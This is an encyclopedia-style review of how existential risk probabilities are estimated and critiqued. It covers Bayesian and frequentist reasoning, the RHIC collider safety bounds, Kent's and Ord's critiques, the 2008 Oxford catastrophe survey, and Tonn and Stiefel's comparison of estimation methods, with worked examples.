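# Academic reviews of the evidence behind existential risk estimates

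## What existential risk estimates are and how they are produced

An existential risk estimate is a probability that humanity will go extinct, or suffer a comparably final disaster, within a stated period. Philosophers, physicists, epidemiologists, professional forecasters and AI researchers have published such estimates. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) catalogues many of them. They range from a chance of about one in ten million a year that an asteroid large enough to cause extinction will hit the Earth to the British astronomer Martin Rees's judgment in 2003 that present civilisation had no better than even odds of lasting the century. People use these figures to compare dangers and to argue for research, and the economist Nicholas Stern used one to decide how heavily to discount the welfare of future generations.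 Much less has been published on how the estimates were produced and how far they should be trusted.

### Hazards, thresholds and periods

The most common definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse from which humanity never recovered would also count. Global catastrophe is a broader category that covers events that do severe harm worldwide, most of which humanity would survive. Bostrom's examples of non-existential disasters include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade.

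Others define existential risk more narrowly or more broadly. The US Congress, in the U.S. Code (2022), restricted the term to human extinction and used a separate term for events that significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, included the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with collapse or extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks that even the basic concept needs work, and in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) she asked, among other things, whether the loss that matters is one of potential or of expected value. These differ if humanity was unlikely to fulfil its potential anyway.

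A hazard is a particular source of danger, such as nuclear war, an asteroid or a pandemic. A severity threshold is the level of harm an event must exceed to count as existential under a given definition. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), stressed in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that estimating the existential risk from nuclear war requires both the chance of a war and the chance that its harm would exceed the threshold.

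The choice of severity threshold can change a risk estimate by a factor of a thousand. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave a 5% chance, over the next hundred years, of a nuclear war that could set off a collapse of civilisation and, later, something worse. They gave a 0.005% chance, over the same period, of a nuclear war that ends all human life or permanently leaves civilisation in a state of great suffering.

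Other entries in Rowe and Beard's catalogue also differ in the event or period they cover. Martin Hellman, an engineer, put the chance of a nuclear war in the next century at 10%. Carl Lundgren calculated that the chance of one during the first sixty-six years of the nuclear age had been 61%. Anthony Barrett and colleagues estimated only the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia in a single year, which they put between 0.001% and 7% with 90% confidence. Treating all of these as estimates of the same risk would be badly misleading, and only Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.005% is a probability of anything like extinction.

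Differences of period, at least, yield to arithmetic. If the probability of a disaster is *p* in each year, and the years are independent of one another, the probability that it happens at least once in a century is

$$P_{100} = 1 - (1 - p)^{100}.$$

If an event has an annual probability of 0.1%, the chance of avoiding it is 0.999 for one year and 0.999^100, or about 0.905, for a hundred years. The probability over a century is therefore about 9.5%. Multiplying the annual probability by a hundred gives 10%, a shortcut that is accurate enough for small risks but very inaccurate for large ones. Converted to a century, Barrett's range runs from about 0.1% to more than 99.9%.

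The formula holds only if the annual probability stays constant, which is a strong assumption for a technology that did not exist a few decades ago or for a danger that governments are trying to reduce. Beard and colleagues generally interpret estimates as assuming that people will keep mitigating the risk about as much as they did when the assessor wrote. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk, though not in every case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists what a reader must know before an extinction probability is informative: its time horizon, the assumptions about how people deploy the technology, the evidence, and the exact endpoint.

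### Two notions of probability

On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of repetitions. Insurers can work this way with house fires. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief. The assessor starts from a prior, meaning a belief that does not yet take account of the evidence at hand, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

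Here *H* is the hypothesis, *E* the evidence, and *P*(*H* | *E*) the belief in *H* after seeing *E*. *E* raises belief in *H* to the extent that *E* is more likely if *H* is true than it is overall. The result is subjective, but the assessor should give reasons for it, and readers can dispute those reasons or continue the updating themselves.

Researchers in this field mostly use Bayesian probability because frequentist probability requires a record of relevant events, and there is no record of human extinctions. Even for lesser disasters, the record is often too short. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid of a certain size that has a 0.4% chance of striking each year. There is about a two-in-three chance that a hundred years of records would contain no strike, and an analyst who simply counted strikes would then put the rate at zero. Records of near misses help, but analysts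 have to decide how near a miss must be to count. There is also a selection effect, because any event that wiped out humanity would have left nobody to record it. The absence of such events from the record therefore partly reflects the fact that people survived to read it.

Public health is an exception, where many researchers and officials still prefer frequencies. The Bayesian approach also has the drawback that the prior can largely determine the answer when evidence is thin, as it is for existential risk. In most sciences, a poor prior does little harm because later evidence outweighs it.

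### Where the numbers come from

Reviewers sort the methods in slightly different ways, but four families cover nearly everything.

Extrapolation means estimating a future probability from the frequency or size distribution of past events. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) based their estimate on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, its chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. At one in 87,000 a year, it would have been about one in ten. They concluded that the annual risk is almost guaranteed to be below one in 14,000 and likely to be below one in 87,000, or roughly 0.1% a century. These bounds cover only natural causes, and the record of human survival is not similarly reassuring about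 nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

Modelling breaks an unprecedented event into parts that researchers know something about. A toy model is a deliberately simple version that combines a few probabilities, often by multiplying them along a chain of events. For example, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that laboratory work on more transmissible influenza would start a pandemic. They used past accidents to estimate a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year, then multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection would spread globally. The result was roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

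Some estimates use more elaborate models. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes through AND and OR gates, with a probability for each cause. Barrett and colleagues used one for accidental nuclear war. In a Bayesian network, each variable's probability depends on the state of the variables that influence it, so the network can represent causes that tend to occur together. Some researchers instead adapt large existing models of the climate or of epidemics.

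Expert elicitation means collecting probabilities from people chosen for their knowledge. It is called structured when the organisers follow a set procedure, such as training, rounds of revision or an exchange of reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a structured tournament from June to October 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

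An individual subjective judgment is a probability that one person gives without stating how they got from the evidence to the number. Rees's estimate of even odds is the standard example. Such a judgment may draw on a great deal of knowledge, but readers who disagree can't point to a specific step they think is wrong.

Purely analytical arguments fall outside these four and use almost no evidence about specific dangers. The best known is the doomsday argument. In one version, the astrophysicist Richard Gott supposed that the present is a random moment in the history of the species. There is then a 2.5% chance that the present falls in the last fortieth of that history. Since some 200,000 years have already passed, this means a 2.5% chance that humanity has less than about 5,100 years left. Beard and colleagues note that another version produced a 20% chance of humanity not surviving the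 next century.

Published estimates often combine these families of methods. Hellman, for example, took the rate of serious nuclear crises from history, but based the chance that a crisis would end in the use of a nuclear weapon on the personal guesses of people who had lived through the Cuban missile crisis.

### Why reviewers grade the process

The usual way to test a forecaster is to wait and compare her stated probabilities with what happens. She is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often the events happen, for example if it rains on about a tenth of the days for which she gave a 10% chance of rain. Forecasting researchers also use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event can be the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

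Scoring forecasts this way does not work for extinction. If humanity is alive in 2100, the specialists' 6% earns a penalty of 0.0036 and the superforecasters' 1% a penalty of 0.0001. The superforecasters score better, but both groups overwhelmingly expected survival, so this one result is almost no evidence about whose estimate was better. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be left to compute scores. Betting has the same problem. The forecasting website Metaculus hosts a question on human extinction by 2100 and has to ask its users to answer in good faith, because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

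*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes two partial substitutes for scoring long-range forecasts against outcomes. One is to score people on early warning signs that resolve within a few years. The other is "reciprocal scoring", in which two teams of proven forecasters each try to predict the other team's median answer. Reciprocal scoring gives feedback in days, but it measures agreement among good forecasters, and the paper recommends treating it warily as an imperfect stand-in for accuracy. Skill at short range also may not carry over to long range. In earlier tournaments, superforecasters' accuracy fell markedly on questions more than a year ahead.

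Reviewers look at what evidence an author used, how the author turned it into a number, how much of the uncertainty the final figure reflects, and whether someone else could repeat the process. A good process does not guarantee a correct probability, and a guess may happen to be right, but nobody can tell which guesses are right.

Rating a method does not show whether a particular estimate made with it is sound. A reviewer may find that toy models generally handle uncertainty poorly, but this leaves open whether a given author chose sensible inputs. For example, the virologist Ron Fouchier applied the same toy model as Lipsitch and Inglesby to the same influenza risk. He objected that their accident data ignored newer safety standards, and his probability differed from theirs by more than seven orders of magnitude. The two results cannot both be close to the truth, yet any rating of the method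 applies equally to both. Choosing between them requires examining the accident records and the safety measures.

A list of estimates involves neither kind of assessment. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a page called *Estimation of existential risk* that links to a database of such estimates from April 2020. Lists like this help readers find numbers, but an entry shows only that somebody published the figure.

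The main reviews, with two forecasting studies that bear on them, are these:

- 2013: Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, compare seven methods that researchers could use to estimate the probability of human extinction.
- 2018: Rowe and Beard survey the methods in use and annotate published estimates, hazard by hazard.
- 2020: Beard and colleagues rate ten methods on four criteria. Beard and colleagues had put the article online on 3 December 2019, so some authors cite it under that year.
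- 2020: Baum replies to them in the journal *Futures*, on severity, effort and the use of the numbers.
- 2022: Karger and colleagues set out how forecasting tournaments could cope with questions that resist scoring.
- 2025: Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, publish the journal account of the 2022 tournament, in which four months of discussion barely moved either side.

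## Early scrutiny of catastrophe probabilities, 1999 to 2010

Physicists were arguing about how to bound a tiny chance of disaster more than a decade before Tonn and Stiefel compared methods. The argument was about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. He dismissed black holes but raised another hypothetical danger, the strangelet, which he also thought was "not plausible". The press took up the story anyway. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, the laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

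A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Theory suggests that any strangelet would be positively charged, so it would attract electrons and remain harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, and keep growing, perhaps until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

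### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

The empirical case for safety relied on cosmic rays, fast nuclei from space that have been hitting other matter for billions of years. If such collisions could make a dangerous strangelet, some should have done so already, with visible results.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, identified a weakness in the simplest version of this argument, which relies on the Moon's survival. Anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon moves at great speed and would probably break apart in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest and survive. Dar and colleagues therefore looked at the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in the gas that forms new stars and later destroy those stars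 in explosions resembling supernovae.

Dar and colleagues calculated that if each RHIC collision had a chance *p* of making a slow strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets, and a typical galaxy would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and they would have noticed if strangelets raised that rate by half, so *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is less than one in 500 million a year, or one in 50 million over the ten years that Brookhaven planned to run the machine. If strangelets consumed stars very slowly, the bound would be a hundred times weaker. They concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

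The Brookhaven panel's revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), covered three dangers. The panel calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would reach at most 10⁻²² of the strength required to form a black hole. It also considered vacuum decay, in which empty space is unstable and a violent enough event could tip it into another state, with the destruction spreading at the speed of light. Roughly 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ planned for RHIC. The ratio puts an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

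For strangelets they went back to the Moon, and their bound depended heavily on which lunar collisions they counted as equivalent to RHIC's:

| Lunar collisions counted | Upper bound on disaster over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older accelerator's lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no bound at all) |

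The supernova bound would also fail if a strangelet lasted long enough to come to rest near the collider but decayed long before it could reach a new star. Jaffe and colleagues considered such assumptions contrived and took the first row of the table very seriously. But they admitted that a worst-case analysis leaves "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", so they relied on theory. To be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, last long enough in small lumps, carry a negative charge and form in a hot collision. They thought each of these unlikely.

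### Kent on acceptable risk

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, set aside the theoretical arguments and asked whether the empirical bounds would be reassuring on their own. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), he described several ways in which the bounds could fail. He turned to policy in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), where he wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may go ahead.

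Kent thought that the physicists had left out the size of the loss. A one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a one in 100,000 chance to 60,000. He argued that RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that standard risk analysis treats a chance of an enormous loss as at least as bad as losing the expected amount for certain. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd" in *New Scientist*. Kent's argument is stronger, although 120 is only an upper bound on the expected deaths, and he stressed that the true risk might well be zero.

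Kent also found plain errors. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at their bound of one in 500 million a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven report had said that a bound of roughly one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The panel withdrew the remark after Kent objected, but by his account the US government had already authorised the experiments based partly on the original text.

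In a 2015 note, Kent added that the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The panel's figures correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Bounds set at the usual 95% confidence would be about three times weaker. The note also corrects a factor-of-two error Kent had made in copying one of the panel's figures.

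To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent looked at British policy on radioactive waste. The regulator required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. The events it covered would typically kill fewer than ten people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than that, so a consistent policy would require a catastrophe risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. This limit does not take future people into account. Kent roughly estimated that the Earth could support another 10¹⁷ lives, and counting them lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He conceded that this last step was controversial.

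Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on others. He took more seriously the complaint that he had ignored the benefits of the research. He answered that benefits might justify a risk but could not make it negligible, which is how the physicists had described it. He wanted society to agree on limits in advance, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

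In the same paper, Kent also made an early attempt to trace a published catastrophe probability to its source. In a 1959 magazine interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent checked the Los Alamos study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. It gives strong reasons why this would not happen, but it gives no probability and no way to derive one. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

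### What survival can show

The bound on vacuum decay had a further weakness, because it treated human existence as evidence that no such event had happened within reach of the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that this ignores observer selection. Observers exist only in places that have survived, so they would find no such event in their past even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years.

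Tegmark and Bostrom's correction uses the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, few regions would stay intact for that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed and multiplied it by the chance that a region survives until time *t*, which is $e^{-t/\tau}$, where τ is the average number of years between catastrophes. A formation date as late as the Earth's would then be very improbable unless τ was large. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such events occur less than once per billion years. The Brookhaven report implied that nature triggers these disasters at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would, so they put the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

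In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the derivation contained a fundamental error. A strangelet or an asteroid can't destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so for most hazards we can't infer from the Earth's formation date how often catastrophes happen. This seems correct, but vacuum decay would ruin a region whether or not it contained planets. In the extended version of their paper, where they thank Kent for spotting loopholes, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only for vacuum decay and rely on the survival of other planets and old stars for the other hazards. Kent's other objection weakens the accelerator figure more, because the factor of a thousand depends on the Brookhaven panel's preferred assumptions and shrinks to ten under more cautious ones. He also disputed that 10⁻¹² was "reassuringly small", since it is a thousand times his own limit.

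### The chance that the argument is wrong

Each of these papers found a fault in an earlier argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that experience into a general point about small probabilities. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report can only supply *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. The probability that matters is

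$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A),$$

where ¬*A* means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in 10 million. This is a hundred times the stated risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues used one in 1,000 for both unknowns in their own example and arrived at just over one in a million.

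The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so only the numbers that go into it can be disputed. The total risk can't be lower than *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) × *P*(¬*A*), however small a figure the report gives, but the formula does not determine either of those probabilities.

There is at least some evidence about the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff make dose errors in 1% to 2% of drug administrations. Neither rate applies directly to theoretical physics, and Ord and colleagues suggest judging separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Models can fail even when physicists understand the theory and know that the stakes are high. The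 designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one isotope of lithium. The calculation by Dar and colleagues takes about thirty steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to bound.

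The other unknown, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate, and the size of the correction depends on it. If it were also one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw would leave the total at one in a billion. Jaffe and colleagues had similarly argued that ways of evading the cosmic-ray bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Finding a flaw can even lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues treat the neglect of observer selection as a demonstrated flaw in the RHIC safety case, but Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound was tighter than that of Dar and colleagues.

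Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN was about to start. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and said that the safety report should not be the last word. But they praised the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for building their case in layers, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one is wrong. Black holes should evaporate. If they do not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced ones that stopped inside the Earth. If that reasoning also fails, the long lives of dense stars would show that no dangerous kind exists.

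Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference in 2008. No single argument could support such a figure, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is dozens of orders of magnitude larger. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year raises the same problem. If an argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, one would have to know that the risk given a flaw was below 10⁻¹².

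As a remedy, Ord and colleagues propose more independent arguments, replication, and a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real. Sandberg later applied this advice to Tegmark and Bostrom's result in blog posts gathered under *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*. He found the result reassuring but wanted other papers to back it up, because experts disagree about the fundamentals of reasoning from observer selection.

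Ord and colleagues accept that their paper may be wrong. But in their example, even a reader who gave it only a 10% chance of being right would have to raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million. The correction matters little for large estimates, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

The conference at which Mangano spoke also produced a set of much larger numbers, with no published argument behind them. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, held the meeting on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008. The organisers circulated an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers:

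| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
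| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people responded or who they were. The Oxford Martin School's notice, *Conference* (2008), described the speakers as leading experts and the audience as scholars from many disciplines. *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (IEET, 2008) mentions that contributors to a new book on catastrophic risks attended, as did a journalist. People who choose to spend four days on global catastrophes may well rate them as more likely than their colleagues do. A single questionnaire also covered every hazard, so an astronomer's guess about engineered pandemics could count as much as a virologist's.

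The authors told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They expected several biases, including the availability heuristic (judging events as more likely when examples come easily to mind) and unpacking bias (giving a danger more probability when a question splits it into parts). They also noted that their list did not include all the biggest risks. Respondents added climate disasters, totalitarian world government, asteroids and physics experiments. Readers also cannot add up the rows, because some categories overlap, as when a nuclear war also counts as a war.

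Later reports still reused the figures, probably in large part because of the survey's format. It covered eight dangers with the same deadline and the same three levels of harm, so readers could easily compare AI with pandemics, and a median from an Oxford conference looks like the consensus of a field. The document had a technical report number and a recommended citation, and the Future of Humanity Institute presented it on its *Global Catastrophic Risks* site as its first research report. Later writers also had few alternatives. Nobody had accident records or a history of smaller disasters from which to extrapolate the risk from nanotechnology weapons or superintelligent AI, and the collider papers, though careful, dealt with a hazard that most physicists thought did not exist.

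## Tonn and Stiefel's comparison of seven methods, 2013

In 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, political scientists at the University of Tennessee, published the first of the main reviews in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Researchers and commissions had called the risk of human extinction high, but according to Tonn and Stiefel, none of their estimates rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. This criticism seems fair for Rees's even odds and the Oxford medians, but not for the collider papers.

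The claim is the article's starting point, not its result. Tonn and Stiefel compared methods that researchers could use and did not grade a sample of published numbers, so readers can't use the article to judge whether to trust any particular estimate. The article includes its own extinction estimate, but Beard and colleagues left it out of their catalogue because they thought Tonn and Stiefel had clearly meant it only as an illustration.

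Four of the seven methods were traditional: simple elicitation, the "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities, and Bayesian networks. The other three, which Tonn and Stiefel called innovative, were influence modelling based on environmental scans, elicitation anchored on extinction scenarios, and possible-worlds modelling.

### Simple elicitation and the whole evidence approach

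In simple elicitation, an assessor gives an individual subjective judgment, as Rees did. Tonn and Stiefel also called this a holistic assessment, reached "through informed reflection and contemplation". It takes little time, but two people may both answer 5% for very different reasons, one fearing pandemics and the other AI, and their answers would not show the difference.

The whole evidence Bayesian approach makes the assessor show more of her reasoning. As Beard and colleagues describe it, she divides the overall risk into mutually exclusive threats, then judges how probable each one is and how likely it would be to end humanity. The total is

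$$P(\text{extinction}) = \sum_i P(T_i)\,P(\text{extinction} \mid T_i),$$

where the *T*ᵢ are the threats. Nuclear war and an engineered pandemic are not mutually exclusive, since both could happen in the same century, so the assessor has to treat the combination as a separate case. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| What happens this century | Probability | Chance of extinction in that case | Contribution to the total |
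|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war only | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Engineered pandemic only | 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Both | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Neither | 86% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

The total is about 0.46%. A reader who thinks humanity would have a 40% chance of dying out after both disasters can change that one entry and get about 0.66%. The main advantage over a holistic guess is that people can argue about a single row of the table. In this example, the least probable case also contributes the most, and an assessor who considered each hazard separately would have missed it. The drawback is that the number of cases grows quickly. Six hazards that can each happen or not make 64 combinations, and nobody has relevant experience of most of them.

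### Evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities

The probabilities in an ordinary assessment must add up to one. If an assessor gives survival 75%, she has given extinction 25%, even if she has no evidence for extinction. With imprecise probabilities, she can leave part of the total uncommitted.

In evidential reasoning, the assessor takes one body of evidence at a time and states how strongly it supports survival and extinction. She leaves out her prior beliefs so that others can judge the effect of the evidence separately. In Beard and colleagues' example, which covers the next thousand years, an assessor looking at evidence about how well people adapt to environmental change might assign 0.3 to survival and 0.1 to extinction, leaving 0.6 uncommitted.

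The lower probability of an outcome is the share of probability assigned to it based on the evidence. The upper probability is one minus the share assigned to the opposite outcome. In this case the probability of extinction lies between 0.1 and 0.7, and that of survival between 0.3 and 0.9. The ranges are wide because the limited evidence leaves much of the probability unassigned.

Tonn had worked on the mathematics of such ranges long before, in *Constructing Lower Probabilities* (Wagner and Tonn 2013), a paper from the early 1990s that went online in 2013. Wagner and Tonn discuss what to do when a question "resists direct assessment because of its remoteness from our experience". Their strategy is to find a related question that people can assess, and to work out which answers to the original question are consistent with each answer to the related one. For extinction, the related question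 might be how well societies will cope with a changing environment. Suppose an assessor assigns a probability of 0.3 to societies coping so well that humanity must survive, 0.1 to their failing so badly that it must die out, and 0.6 to something in between that is consistent with both survival and extinction. These probabilities produce exactly the figures above.

The assessor then has to combine her bodies of evidence. Beard and colleagues say only that "combination functions" do this and do not name one. The best known is Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, and it is a convenient way to see how such a function works. Suppose a second body of evidence, perhaps about new weapons, gives 0.2 to survival and 0.3 to extinction and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The first step is to multiply every part of one assessment by every part of the other:

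| | Second: survival 0.2 | Second: extinction 0.3 | Second: uncommitted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: survival 0.3** | 0.06 survival | 0.09 conflict | 0.15 survival |
| **First: extinction 0.1** | 0.02 conflict | 0.03 extinction | 0.05 extinction |
| **First: uncommitted 0.6** | 0.12 survival | 0.18 extinction | 0.30 uncommitted |

Where one side supports an outcome and the other is uncommitted, the product goes to that outcome. Where one supports survival and the other extinction, the two conflict. The conflicting products add up to 0.11. Dempster's rule discards them and divides everything else by the remaining 0.89, so that the total is one again:

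$$\text{survival} = \frac{0.33}{0.89} \approx 0.37, \qquad \text{extinction} = \frac{0.26}{0.89} \approx 0.29, \qquad \text{uncommitted} = \frac{0.30}{0.89} \approx 0.34.$$

Combining the two bodies of evidence puts the probability of extinction between 0.29 and about 0.63. The uncommitted part falls to 0.34, from 0.6 in one body of evidence and 0.5 in the other.

That last step is valid only if the two bodies of evidence are independent. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes a different rule for cases where independence is doubtful. If an assessor accidentally counted the first body of evidence twice, Dempster's rule would raise the support for survival from 0.30 to 0.48 and cut the uncommitted part from 0.60 to 0.38, although she had learned nothing new. This is a problem for estimates of extinction because much of the evidence overlaps. For instance,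 the record of human adaptability and the long survival of the species are largely the same history.

Discarding the conflict can also produce absurd results. In an example the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published in 1979, one doctor gives a 99% probability to a brain tumour and 1% to meningitis, and another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to meningitis. Dempster's rule makes meningitis certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Experts on extinction also disagree sharply, so the choice of rule for combining their estimates could matter about as much as the evidence.

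Keeping the range is still useful for decisions. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) set out patterns of lower and upper extinction probabilities over a thousand years and considered what society should do in each case. They described six levels of action, from doing nothing to reorganising economies around reducing the risk, as in an extreme war. A government might reasonably respond differently to a risk between 4% and 6% than to one between 0% and 10%, though both have a midpoint of 5%.

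### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is useful when one condition affects several dangers at once. The assessor starts from the outcome she wants to study and works backwards, drawing arrows from causes to effects. She then fills in a table for each variable, giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities.

A small invented example has three variables. There is a 20% chance of severe international tension. With tension, the chance of a nuclear war is 20%, and the chance that governments fail to contain a dangerous pandemic is 30%. Without it, these chances are 1% and 5%. Averaged over both cases, war has a probability of

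$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 4.8\%,$$

and the same calculation for the uncontained pandemic gives 10%. Someone who treated the two disasters as unrelated would multiply these and put the chance of both at 0.48%. The network gives

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 1.24\%,$$

or about two and a half times as much, because tension makes both more likely.

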